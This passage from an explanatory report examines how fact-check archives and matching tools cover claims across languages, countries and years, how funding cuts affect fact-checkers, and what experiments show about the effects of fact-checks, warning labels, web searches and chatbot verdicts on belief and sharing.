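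Individual contracts could end before the programme does. UTS (2025), an Australian university, reported that Meta's agreement with the Australian organisation AAP FactCheck would expire at the end of 2026. Google had already stopped funding AAP FactCheck.

### Tiplines for private messages

Labels and notes do not help with a rumour in a family chat. Community Notes excludes private posts and messages, and encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading what its users send one another. People can instead forward the rumour to a tipline, which is a messaging account. Software searches past fact-checks and replies with a match, or passes the message to a person if it finds none.

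Fact-checkers use Check, open-source software made by the technology non-profit Meedan, to run tiplines and manage incoming messages. Cofacts in Taiwan offers a similar service on the messaging app LINE, but volunteers write many of its replies.

Tiplines have an advantage over a public search page because users don't have to work out what to type. They can forward a recording of ten health tips and leave the software to find the one about water. This makes the search harder, and errors are difficult to catch. Other readers may point out a wrong label on a public post, but only the person who asked sees a tipline's reply, and they asked because they didn't know the answer.

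A cautiously designed tipline would send the user the claim the article checked and its verdict, and ask whether this was the claim they meant. If the user said no, their message would go to a fact-checker, and the operators could add it to their test queries as an example of a wrong match.

### Why live captions stalled

Squash, an experiment at the Duke Reporters' Lab, tried to show verdicts while a politician was still speaking. Software turned the speech into text, compared the statements with existing fact-checks, and displayed any match on the viewer's screen.

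The early versions made too many wrong matches. Speech recognition introduced errors, and a sentence could share a subject with a fact-check without making the same claim. The team added a tool called Gardener that let a person remove bad matches before viewers saw them. This made the system safer, but someone had to judge each match within seconds.

The shortage of fact-checks was harder to fix. In 2021 Bill Adair, the lab's director, concluded that the database held too few for Squash to work well. Politicians made many claims that nobody had checked, so the screen stayed empty for long periods.

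Few statements in a speech would match a published fact-check, so even a low error rate would make a large share of the captions wrong. Current language models would probably reject many of the false matches, but they can't find a past verdict on a statement that no fact-checker has examined. Verifying a speech live would be a different service with different risks.

### Do the tools save fact-checkers time?

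Full Fact's tools reverse the usual search by starting with claims that fact-checkers have already examined, then searching newspapers, social media and radio for people repeating them. A fact-checker can then ask a politician or an editor for a correction without redoing the research.

Google's charity, Google.org, gave Full Fact $2 million and lent it seven employees to develop this software. Floodpage (2021) reports in *How fact checkers and Google.org are fighting misinformation* that the tools could detect and group more than 100,000 claims a day, a thousand times as many as before. They worked in English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, and fact-checkers in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Argentina also used them.

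Those figures measure how much text the software processes, not how many hours a fact-checker saves. A tool that finds more claims can create more work if somebody has to sort through them. Time savings are plausible but need to be measured directly.

A rough calculation shows how much time matching could save. Suppose a newsroom publishes 40 fact-checks a month and spends five hours on each, or 200 hours in total. In Singh and colleagues' COVID-19 collection, 10.3% of fact-checks came after another organisation had dealt with a similar claim. At that rate, about four of the 40 would be repeats, which take about 20 hours in total. Reading ten candidate matches for each of the 40 claims, at 15 seconds per match, would take an hour and 40 minutes.

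The newsroom could therefore save up to 19 hours, or 9% of its time. The real saving would be smaller, because staff would have found some of the earlier articles with an ordinary search and might still need to write a version for their own readers. A tool that searched only one language would probably miss more than half of the repeats. A newsroom that follows politicians who often repeat themselves could save more.

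An organisation could test a matching tool by randomly assigning incoming claims to be checked with or without it and recording how long each check takes, including time spent on irrelevant fact-checks the tool suggests. It should also have someone compare the quality of the verdicts, since checkers could save time by copying an outdated fact-check.

A lack of funding may settle the matter before such a test does. Full Fact (2025) announced in October that Google had ended its support. Google had provided more than £1 million the previous year, either directly or through funds that it backs. Technology companies had provided over a third of Full Fact's annual income.

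### Archives that fact-checkers control

Google's withdrawal strengthened the case for an archive that does not depend on one company. Adair urged fact-checkers to keep adding ClaimReview tags and to maintain their own database that they could offer to new search tools and AI companies. Duke's Fact-Check Insights already does part of this, though it can include only articles that publishers have tagged.

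Europe also has plans for a shared archive. The EU's 2022 code of practice on disinformation, which several large platforms signed, included a commitment to create a repository governed by representatives of fact-checkers. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids to set up a European network of fact-checkers, with a common repository among its tasks.

Fact-checkers who jointly controlled a shared archive could agree on rules for corrections, copyright and access by AI companies, and could preserve the articles of members that close. The archive would need staff and steady funding. In the IFCN survey cited by Ryan, three quarters of fact-checkers described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, so most could not pay for an archive themselves. Governments could fund it, but some readers would then doubt its independence, particularly when it held verdicts on those governments.

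## What the index misses: languages, countries and years

A search can return nothing for three reasons: nobody has checked the claim, a fact-check exists but isn't in the index, or the fact-check is in the index but the search failed to retrieve it. The user sees the same empty page in each case, but the system's operators need to know the reason because each problem has a different remedy.

### Three factors

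The chance that someone who enters a false claim gets a useful answer is the product of three shares:

chance of a useful answer = c × i × s

Here c is the share of circulating false claims that a fact-checker has examined, i is the share of those that have a fact-check in the index, and s is the share of those that the search finds. Coverage is c × i, and a better search raises only s, so it can't improve coverage.

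The next table uses invented figures for two languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Checked (c) | 50% | 20% |
| Indexed (i) | 80% | 50% |
| Found (s) | 90% | 60% |
| Useful answer | 36% | 6% |

Speakers of language A get a useful answer six times as often. No single share differs by more than a factor of 2.5, but the differences multiply across the steps.

| Remedy for language B | Share that changes | New chance of a useful answer |
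|---|---|---|
| Train the search on this language, or translate the queries | Found, from 60% to 90% | 9% |
| Crawl the publishers that do not use tags | Indexed, from 50% to 100% | 12% |
| Pay for more fact-checkers | Checked, from 20% to 40% | 12% |

In this example, crawling the missing publishers helps as much as doubling the number of checked claims, and it is far cheaper because the articles already exist.

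An index is more likely to include a claim that several organisations have checked. If each fact-check has an independent 50% chance of being indexed, a claim with three fact-checks has an 87.5% chance of appearing at least once. Most claims have only one fact-check, so their chance in this example is 50%.

### A thousand claims that somebody had checked

Yang and colleagues tested Google's fact-check search with 1,000 false claims drawn at random from the English part of FakeCovid, a dataset of published fact-checks about COVID-19 from Poynter and Snopes. Fact-checkers had therefore already checked every claim, so c was 100% and the test removes that factor from the three.

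In December 2022 they sent each claim to Google's API. Only 15.8% of the claims returned any results, with 10.1% returning one and 5.7% returning more. Nearly all of these results were on the right topic. The gap therefore lay in indexing or search, and i × s was about 16% at most. If half of all false claims in circulation had a fact-check, a member of the public would have got an answer less than 8% of the time. The real figure might be lower, because the queries were fact-checkers' tidy summaries rather than raw posts.

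We can't tell from this result how much of the gap came from fact-checks missing from the index and how much from the search failing to find them. An index that held about 18% of the claims, with a search that found 90% of those, would give the same result as an index that held 90% with a search that found about 18%. Yang and colleagues suggest that many fact-checks were online but lacked the ClaimReview tags that Google needs to detect them.

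Their data suggest that the search was also at fault. The 1,000 claims included different versions of the same rumour, such as the advice to drink water every 15 minutes with and without the mention of the Japanese doctors. The researchers found 21 groups of such versions, and in eight of them the versions returned no fact-check in common. If one wording returns a relevant article and another does not, the article is in the index and the search missed it for the second wording. However, some groups were loosely matched, so part of the difference may be legitimate.

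Longer claims also tended to return fewer results. The rank correlation between a claim's length and its number of results was −0.17 for all 1,000 claims, and −0.40 for the 158 that returned something. Yang and colleagues considered these correlations too weak to matter, but with so many claims neither is likely to be due to chance. Shaar and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the tool couldn't handle long queries. Someone who gets no results may find some by searching again with fewer or different words.

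No comparable audit seems to have followed, so the 15.8% describes Google's tool as it was four years ago. The researchers also noticed that the API and the public website did not always return the same results. A new audit could distinguish failed searches from gaps in the index by checking, for each query that returned nothing, whether the known fact-check was among the publisher's entries in the index.

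Counting everything in Google's collection is harder, because the API returns only search results, not a complete list. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gets around this by using broad search terms. Its January edition has four claims from PolitiFact and one from the Australian Associated Press. Such a low count may mean that the publisher published few fact-checks that fortnight, that it left out the tags, or that the search terms didn't suit its subjects.

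### Urdu posts and English answers

In Pikuliak and colleagues' MultiClaim dataset, 85,814 of the 205,751 fact-checks (42%) are in English. None are in Urdu, although 378 of the dataset's posts are.

Every post in the dataset is linked to a fact-check, so fact-checkers had examined those Urdu posts but published the results in another language. For every language with more than 100 posts paired with fact-checks in another language in MultiClaim, those fact-checks are in English. An Urdu speaker who searches only in Urdu finds nothing, and one who searches across all languages may find an article they can't read. The system should at least translate the claim and the verdict.

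Fact-checks in Urdu may exist even though MultiClaim has none, because the collection covers 142 organisations and Ryan's census lists three times as many projects. Fact-checkers are also publishing in more languages. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 60.6% of organisations published in more than one language at least occasionally, up from 52.5% a year earlier, and 55.5% used AI tools for translation.

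An index can include many languages and still cover some of them poorly. The copy of Google's public feed used in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* contained 78 languages, according to language-detection software. That is more than the 70 in which the Duke Reporters' Lab finds active projects, perhaps because such software misjudges short texts. Three Indian sites (Factly, Fact Crescendo and YouTurn) supplied about 45% of the entries, and none of the eight largest publishers was American. A search tool built on that feed would serve India much better than the United States. The imbalance probably reflects which publishers used Google's web form, not which published the most fact-checks.

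### Claims that cross languages and change

The 2025 journal version of the study by Quelle and colleagues is the largest measurement of how often claims recur. Of its 264,487 fact-checks, 10.26% examined a claim that was checked more than once, and 32.26% of the repeated claims appeared in more than one language. Both shares are slightly lower than in the 2023 version. The researchers report more than 27,000 repeated claims, but that is 10.26% of all the fact-checks, so the figure appears to count articles, and there would be at most half as many distinct claims.

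These shares depend heavily on how similar two texts must be to count as the same claim. In the 2023 data, about 32% of fact-checks counted as repeats with a similarity threshold of 0.8, and about 7% with a threshold of 0.9. The team chose 0.875. In the final hand check at that setting, only seven of 100 groups contained claims that did not belong together. The software therefore rarely grouped claims wrongly, though it may have missed many matches.

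Claims also change over time, which Quelle and colleagues call drift. Their software linked similar claims into chains, so a group could include two claims that were not very similar but were connected by intermediate versions. Among pairs in the same group in the 2023 data, the average similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.73 over a year. A system with a similarity threshold of 0.75 would accept the average pair at first but reject it twelve months later, although the rumour was the same.

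The best remedy is to store new wordings as they appear. When a person confirms that "Take a sip of warm water every 20 minutes" matches the PolitiFact article, the system can add that sentence to the index and link it to the article. The next version of the rumour then has a closer match in the index. This raises the share of fact-checks that the search finds, without anyone checking the claim again.

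Quelle and colleagues also found that claims change more when they move between languages, but the effect was tiny. Each extra link in a chain lowered the similarity between its two ends by about 0.06, and each change of language lowered it by a further 0.001. Even that difference may come from the embedding model, which can score a faithful translation slightly below the original. The study compared fact-checkers' summaries rather than the posts themselves, so some of the drift also comes from differences in how journalists write.

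### Sharing verdicts or checking locally

Quelle and colleagues conclude from these results that fact-checkers should share more across borders and that local checking remains essential. Cross-border sharing and local checking compete for funding, so it matters how far the evidence supports each.

Sharing fact-checks across languages looks to be of little benefit to a newsroom that wants to avoid duplicate work. If about a tenth of fact-checks are repeats and a third of those cross languages, only about 3% have a counterpart in another language. In the 2023 data, 81% of the claims that crossed languages stayed within one language family. Language families can be broad, though, and Indo-European includes English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi.

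A more serious flaw in the 3% figure is that it counts a claim as crossing languages only if someone checked it in both. It misses a rumour that spread to Urdu speakers but was never checked in Urdu. The method therefore understates the value of sharing fact-checks most for the languages with the fewest fact-checkers. The posts in MultiClaim are better evidence because they don't depend on two organisations having checked the same claim. Of its 31,305 pairs, 4,212 (13%) link a post to a fact-check in a different language, and the hand check of 87 posts found many more such matches that the dataset had missed.

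Singh and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their study of COVID-19 rumours and recommend searching the fact-checks of all countries, whatever their language. Users won't do this themselves. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) examined messages sent to Indian fact-checkers between March and May 2021. Users had similar concerns in all three languages studied, and some sent claims in more than one language, but none sent content to more than one organisation. If the organisation they asked had no answer but another did, they could have received that answer only through a shared archive.

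Sharing can't replace local work, however, because it helps only with certain subjects. In the 2023 data, "Pfizer" was almost three times as frequent in claims that crossed languages as in those that stayed in one, while "law" and "government" were about half as frequent. A check of a vaccine rumour is useful in most countries, but checking a false claim about a new tax or a school closure requires someone who can phone the local ministry. Quelle and colleagues also found that fact-checkers take longer to check claims that come from another language, and an archive could help them with those claims.

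Of the three factors, sharing raises i and s, and local checking raises c. Searching every language takes few extra resources once the index exists, so operators should do it even for a modest gain. It doesn't replace local checking, so it gives funders no reason to close a local newsroom.

### Trends that come from the collection

Most indexes also cover some years much better than others, and the resulting changes in their totals can look like real trends. The collection by Quelle and colleagues drops from about 7,000 fact-checks a month to 1,000 after March 2022 because it joins two sources that cover different periods. The drop could be misread as a collapse in misinformation after the pandemic, or in fact-checking, but publishers worldwide were still tagging about 8,000 articles a month in early 2024.

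Suppose a feed supplies 1,000 fact-checks every month from 2019 to 2023, and a crawl supplies another 6,000 a month, but only for 2020 and 2021. The monthly total rises from 1,000 to 7,000 in January 2020 and falls back to 1,000 in January 2022, though no publisher has changed its output. A user who searches for a rumour from 2023 gets results only from the feed and sees no explanation for why there are so few.

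The start dates of fact-checking projects create false growth in the same way. The Duke Reporters' Lab counts 229 active projects for 2017 and 464 for 2024. An index that covered all of them perfectly would show a large rise in false claims even if the number of falsehoods people told stayed the same. A broken crawler creates a false decline, because the publisher appears to have closed on the day the crawler failed.

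Plotting each publisher's monthly count shows most of these errors. A drop from 80 articles to none overnight is probably due to a broken crawler, since newsrooms usually shrink over months. Researchers studying trends should use only publishers that the index covers for the whole period. Operators of a search tool can show the date of the newest entry in the user's language, so that readers can see, for instance, that the Polish collection stopped in 2023.

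Counts of fact-checkers have a similar problem. Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, reported 443 active projects in June 2025, and a year later the count was 437. Ryan gives the fall as about 4%, rather than the 1.4% these counts imply, because the lab has since discovered projects it had missed and added them to its earlier totals. The revised figure for June 2025 must be about 455. Trends should therefore come from the latest census alone.

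### Fewer fact-checkers, and where they work

On the revised figures, the number of active projects peaked at 464 in 2024, fell to 441 by the end of 2025 and was 437 on 1 June 2026. That is still more than twice the roughly 180 at the end of 2016. The losses in 2025 were spread fairly evenly across the continents, and the United States fell from 65 projects to 61.

The 437 projects work in 116 countries, so about 40% of the world's countries have none. Certified organisations are rarer. In a November 2025 newsletter, the International Fact-Checking Network reported 18 signatories in Africa, nearly twice as many as five years earlier and one more than in North America. At least 36 of Africa's 54 countries therefore have no signatory based there. If an index accepts only certified publishers, any fact-checks it holds about those countries must come from organisations based elsewhere.

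This can affect which fact-checks a user sees. In the Google test, 53 of the 272 relevant results that Yang and colleagues analysed came from PolitiFact and 47 from AFP. The four African fact-checkers in the list supplied seven in total.

In some countries, coverage depends on very few people. Ryan gives the example of Fact-Check Congo, whose founder, Rosie Pioth, received threats over an investigation and has since left the Republic of the Congo. More than 80 projects work in countries that Reporters Without Borders considers particularly dangerous for journalists. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 29.2% of organisations reported pressure, restrictions or interference from a government. Fact-checkers under such pressure may well avoid some claims by their own officials, and those claims will be missing from every index. New projects still open in difficult places, including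 one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and one in South Sudan in 2025.

### Who pays for the verdicts

Grants were the largest source of income for the surveyed organisations in 2025, at 46.2% of revenue on average. Meta's fact-checking programme followed at 34.3%, down from 45.5% the year before, and TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The averages add up to about 128%, probably because each one leaves out organisations that entered nothing for that source, which would make the true shares lower.

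The dependence on Meta is clearer among its partners. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about the programme, 37.7% received more than half of their revenue from it. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that the programme was the main source of income for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. AFP, another partner, says in a September 2026 report published by Geo News that it checks claims in 26 languages. That is more than a third of the languages in the Duke count, so a single company's decision could affect many parts of an index at once.

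In 2025, revenue fell at 45.3% of the surveyed organisations, and 38.3% cut staff. Coverage of every topic in the survey also declined that year.

| Topic | Organisations covering it, 2024 | Organisations covering it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| Elections and political claims | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| Climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |
| Media reporting | 67.9% | 51.8% |
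| Technology | 58.4% | 43.1% |
| Historical claims | 59.9% | 40.1% |

The network does not know whether organisations narrowed their scope deliberately or ran out of staff. A different mix of respondents could also explain part of the change. The survey asked only whether an organisation covered a topic, not how often. Even so, someone who enters a new climate claim in 2026 is probably less likely to find a fact-check than someone who enters a new election claim. Old climate rumours are less of a problem because their fact-checks remain in the index.

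### How fact-checkers choose their claims

Fact-checkers look for false claims in some places more than others. In the survey, 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of falsehoods they dealt with, compared with 24.8% for YouTube and 13.9% for Telegram. These figures reflect where fact-checkers work, though Facebook may also carry more false claims. More than half of these organisations were in Meta's programme, which pays them to check posts on its platforms, and an hour-long video takes longer to examine than a post. An index built from their articles will therefore be weakest on long videos and private channels.

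Volunteers who write Community Notes seem to choose different claims than professional fact-checkers do. Mantzarlis found notes on 20.5% of the X posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked, compared with the 3% on Instagram. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Part of the difference may be because Meta's programme is much newer. But even on X, most of the debunked posts had no note, so neither the volunteers' output nor the professionals' is a good guide to everything false that circulates.

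Popularity affects coverage most of all, because fact-checkers prefer claims that many people have already seen. Suppose 100 false claims are circulating, of which ten have a million views each and 90 have a thousand each. A newsroom that checks only the ten popular ones has covered 10% of the claims but 99% of the views. An operator who publishes only one of these figures can make the same index look almost useless or almost complete. The share of views is a reasonable measure for a platform that wants to label widely seen posts, but for a tipline that receives messages from family and neighbourhood groups, the share of claims is probably closer to what users will experience.

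## What seeing a fact-check does to belief and sharing

People who receive the right fact-check may still reject it, forget it or forward the rumour anyway. To find out how often a fact-check helps, researchers show one to some people and not to others, then compare the groups' belief (how true they think the claim is), stated intention to share it or actual sharing. Most experiments measure only belief and intention, because researchers can measure those with a survey, while measuring actual sharing requires data on what people post.

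### Reading a whole fact-check

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, with little difference between countries. Seeing the misinformation alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks must have corrected beliefs that people held before the experiment.

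A drop of 0.59 points is about 15% of the scale's full range. This is useful, but too small to turn a typical believer into a disbeliever.

Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. By contrast, Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* reports that in American research on COVID-19 fact-checks, false beliefs fell at once, often most among the most misinformed people, but there was little evidence of a lasting effect. The researchers suggested that the volume of other pandemic news may have overwhelmed the fact-checks. If people do forget a fact-check, that is a reason to show it to them again when the rumour returns.

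### Labels, and people who distrust fact-checkers

A warning label gives readers much less information than an article does, but it still works. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans. Each person judged 12 to 36 headlines, and one group saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in labelled headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%.

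These are relative reductions. If 30 people in 100 believed a headline without a label, about 22 would believe it with one. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9%, which would take the 30 down to about 26, and willingness to share fell by 16.7%.

Warning labels influence even people who distrust their source. Martel and Rand suggest several reasons, including that people fear for their reputation if they share something with a warning on it, and that a warning makes them look at the headline more carefully. Some people may also trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of which headlines to check. If that is common, a search tool has an advantage over a platform's labels, because the user chooses which claim to look up.

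Later studies have not supported the fear, raised by earlier research, that corrections backfire and strengthen the false belief. A 2010 experiment had found this effect among strong conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, a study of Chinese university students, found no backfire.

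Labels do not always reduce belief. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024) tested the "disputed" tags that Twitter put on Donald Trump's false allegations of election fraud. The tags did little or nothing to reduce belief, and Trump voters who knew a lot about politics were more likely to believe the allegations when they saw the tag. These voters had probably heard the allegations many times and knew that Trump's opponents disputed them. "Disputed" also means only that someone disagrees, so an index should not use it in place of a clear "False".

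### Fact-checks sent to subscribers

In these experiments, people saw the fact-check because a researcher showed it to them. Trials on WhatsApp are closer to how a tipline works.

For *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Bowles, Larreguy and Liu worked with Kubatana, a Zimbabwean organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Early in the pandemic, Kubatana sent one message explaining how COVID-19 spreads and, a week later, another debunking fake cures. Such rumours were common, and 30% of those surveyed believed drinking hot water would cure the virus. Each week, a random half of the subscriber lists received the message on Monday and the rest on Saturday. Kubatana surveyed everyone on Thursday, when only the first half had been sent it.

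Those who had received the message scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions, or roughly 7 percentage points more correct answers. Few people would admit to breaking the lockdown, so the researchers gave them a list of activities and asked only how many they had done in the past three days. Some lists included visiting friends or family, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without that item gives the share of people who had made such a visit. This share was 37% without the message and 7% with it.

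The 30-point drop is a rough estimate because only 1–2% of subscribers answered the survey, which left about 220 responses for each combination of message and list. The survey came three days after the message, so it did not measure lasting effects, and it included no questions about sharing.

A longer trial in South Africa tested whether fact-checks also help people judge other claims. For six months, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks, as either a short text or a podcast. Most recipients could also earn money by answering quiz questions about the fact-checks. About 4,500 people, including a control group, completed the final survey.

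People who took the paid quizzes became slightly better at telling true news stories from false ones, even though the fact-checks hadn't covered those stories. The gain was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Recipients of the texts, and of a podcast version with more empathetic language, also said they shared news from social media a little less often. People who weren't paid to learn the content were less attentive and improved little.

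Recipients of the texts opened only about 11% of the links to full articles. The texts still worked at least as well as most of the podcasts, probably because each one stated the conclusion in a sentence. A tipline should also state the conclusion in a sentence and treat the link as an extra.

In *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, Bowles et al. (2022) registered a plan to survey participants again about nine months after the messages ended. That survey could show whether the gains last much longer than two weeks.

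### Why tipline figures can mislead

A tipline can easily count its messages, its returning users and the people who say a reply helped them. These counts do not measure how the replies changed belief or sharing, because the users selected themselves. People who forward a rumour to a tipline usually already doubt it, since those who are sure it is true have no reason to ask.

Suppose 80 of 100 users say the rumour is false after the reply. If 65 of the 100 thought so before they asked, the reply produced a net change of 15 people, not 80.

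Self-selection can also make a helpful service look harmful. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), some people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on each headline. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, those who looked at the verdict were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. The verdict is unlikely to have caused this, because people randomly assigned to see the verdicts showed no such increase. People may have been more inclined to look up headlines they already found believable.

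Kubatana's random timing solves this problem for its own subscribers, but Bowles and colleagues warn that people who sign up for news from a human rights organisation may be unusually receptive. A tipline could run a similar test by asking a random half of its users how true they think the message is before sending its reply, and asking the other half afterwards. The difference between the two groups' answers would show the reply's effect on users, but not on their relatives who would never use a tipline.

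### When the other claims have no label

Labelling some false claims can make unlabelled claims look more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For one group, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". This group rated those six as less accurate than the control group did, but rated the headlines without warnings as somewhat more accurate. A second experiment with 1,568 people found the same pattern in willingness to share.

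The inference is reasonable if readers think fact-checkers examine many headlines. Let p be the probability that a headline is true, in the reader's opinion, and q the share of headlines that the reader thinks fact-checkers examine. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, where fact-checkers make no mistakes and label every false headline they examine, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is:

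p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

If a reader gives a headline a 50% chance of being true and assumes that fact-checkers put a warning on every false headline they examine, seeing no warning should raise that estimate. It rises to 56% for a reader who thinks fact-checkers examine a fifth of headlines, and to 91% for one who thinks they examine nine tenths. Readers who overestimate how many headlines are checked are therefore misled the most.

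The same reasoning applies when a search returns nothing. A user who assumes the index covers most false claims will take an empty result as good evidence that the claim is true, but Google's tool returned nothing for 84% of the false claims in the test by Yang and colleagues.

Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also labelled some true headlines "TRUE", because readers could then see that an unlabelled headline had not been checked. This is hard to do in an index of fact-checks, since fact-checkers publish few "true" verdicts. When a search finds no match, the results page can instead include a note that most false claims have no fact-check.

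A later experiment found no implied truth effect. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw comments from other users correcting four of the false posts. These corrections did not make the remaining posts seem more or less accurate.

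This is weak evidence against an implied truth effect for labels or search tools. People don't expect ordinary users to correct every false post, so they have little reason to infer that an uncorrected post is true. The comments also reduced belief in the posts they corrected by only 1% to 11%, and most of these reductions were not statistically significant. Any side effect on uncorrected posts would have been even smaller and hard to detect.

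Adding a link to a fact-check did little or nothing to make the comments more effective, even though a preview showed the article's title and publisher. Participants could not open the link, so the full article might have persuaded more of them. Still, someone correcting a relative in a family chat should probably explain what is wrong with the claim as well as paste a link.

Fact-checks can also make people doubt true claims. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found this in experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. A test of a new tool should therefore include true claims, because otherwise general distrust will look like better judgement.

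### Searching the open web

Many people who find no fact-check will try an ordinary search engine. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in the United States to test the effect of searching. Professional fact-checkers judged which articles were false or misleading. Studies 1 and 5 compared people who were told to search with people who were not, while the other three questioned the same people before and after a search.

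| Study | Articles and timing | People who rated a false article | Increase in the share of ratings that called it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Popular news, within 48 hours of publication | 1,748 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Popular news, within 48 hours | 1,010 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The same articles as in study 2, 3–6 months later | 982 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | COVID-19 news, within 72 hours | 386 | 6.7 points |
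| 5 | Popular news, within 72 hours | 1,072 | 10.7 points |

In study 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to "false". Study 3 suggests that waiting for fact-checks to appear does not solve the problem.

In study 5, a browser extension recorded participants' Google search results. Belief in false articles rose among people who saw at least 10% unreliable news sites in their results, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not assign these results at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

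The search terms people used seem to affect whether they found unreliable sites. When they entered the headline or URL of the false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" often returned unreliable sites, while those that mentioned only "famine" never did, probably because reliable publishers don't use the phrase "engineered famine".

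A fact-check index with carefully chosen publishers avoids most of this danger. Users can safely paste in the exact headline, which may help the system find a match. In study 5, however, reliable results prevented an increase in belief but did not reduce it. Perhaps those pages covered the subject without addressing the claim, a weakness they would share with fact-checks that match the topic but not the claim.

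Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in study 1 and 15 points in study 5. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* likewise found that searching raised belief in both true and false news, but seeing the full article and its source helped people tell the two apart.

A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, suggests the opposite. Its 104 participants watched false videos and then searched online, after which their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already found the videos rather unconvincing, so the result may not apply to articles that people are inclined to believe. The five experiments by Aslett and colleagues are stronger evidence because they are larger and cover many articles.

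### Verdicts written by language models

A chatbot gives users a verdict instead of a page of search results to interpret, but its mistakes can be persuasive. DeVerna and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 2,159 Americans, who judged 20 true and 20 false political headlines. The study measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points.

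Fact-checks written by people raised discernment, the gap between responses to true and false headlines, by 18 points for belief and 9 points for willingness to share. ChatGPT's verdicts made no significant difference to either. The model correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only three of the 20 true ones as true. It labelled four true headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13. Belief fell by 13 points for the four true headlines labelled false and rose by 9 points for the two false headlines with uncertain verdicts.

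Most of the benefit of the human fact-checks came from the true headlines, which 16% more people believed after seeing a fact-check. An index with so few "true" verdicts can't offer much of that benefit.

Newer models are far more accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a chatbot based on GPT 5.1 that could search the web. It gave the right verdict on 80–91% of headlines, depending on the version and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale after people used the chatbot.

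| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline changed trust about as much as a correct one. Users therefore do not seem to notice the chatbot's errors, although greater accuracy makes harmful answers rarer. The political leaning of the chatbot's news sources mattered much less, and people mostly followed its verdict whether they used the left-leaning or the right-leaning version.

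The experiment probably overstates how much the chatbot helps. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbot had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so it could often look up the published verdict. It may do worse on claims that nobody has checked. The experiment also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may come from having a second chance to answer.

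When the chatbot said it could not verify a false headline, trust in the headline fell by 0.49 points in one study and 0.66 in the other. ChatGPT's unsure responses had the opposite effect in the earlier experiment, perhaps because they were worded differently. Designers of a matching system should therefore test the message shown when no match is found as carefully as the display of a verdict.

### From belief to sharing

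None of these experiments observed what people actually shared.

| Experiment | Belief | Sharing | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fact-checks in four countries | Yes | No | Immediately, and more than two weeks later |
| Warning labels, 21 experiments | Yes | Stated intention | Immediately |
| WhatsApp messages in Zimbabwe | Knowledge of facts | No | Three days later |
| WhatsApp messages in South Africa | Yes | People's own reports of how often they share | After six months of messages |
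| Warnings on some false headlines | Yes | Stated intention | Immediately |
| Comments under Facebook posts | Yes | Stated intention | Immediately |
| Online searches | Yes | No | Immediately |
| ChatGPT 3.5 verdicts | Yes | Stated intention | Immediately |
| GPT 5.1 verdicts | Trust in the headline | No | Immediately |

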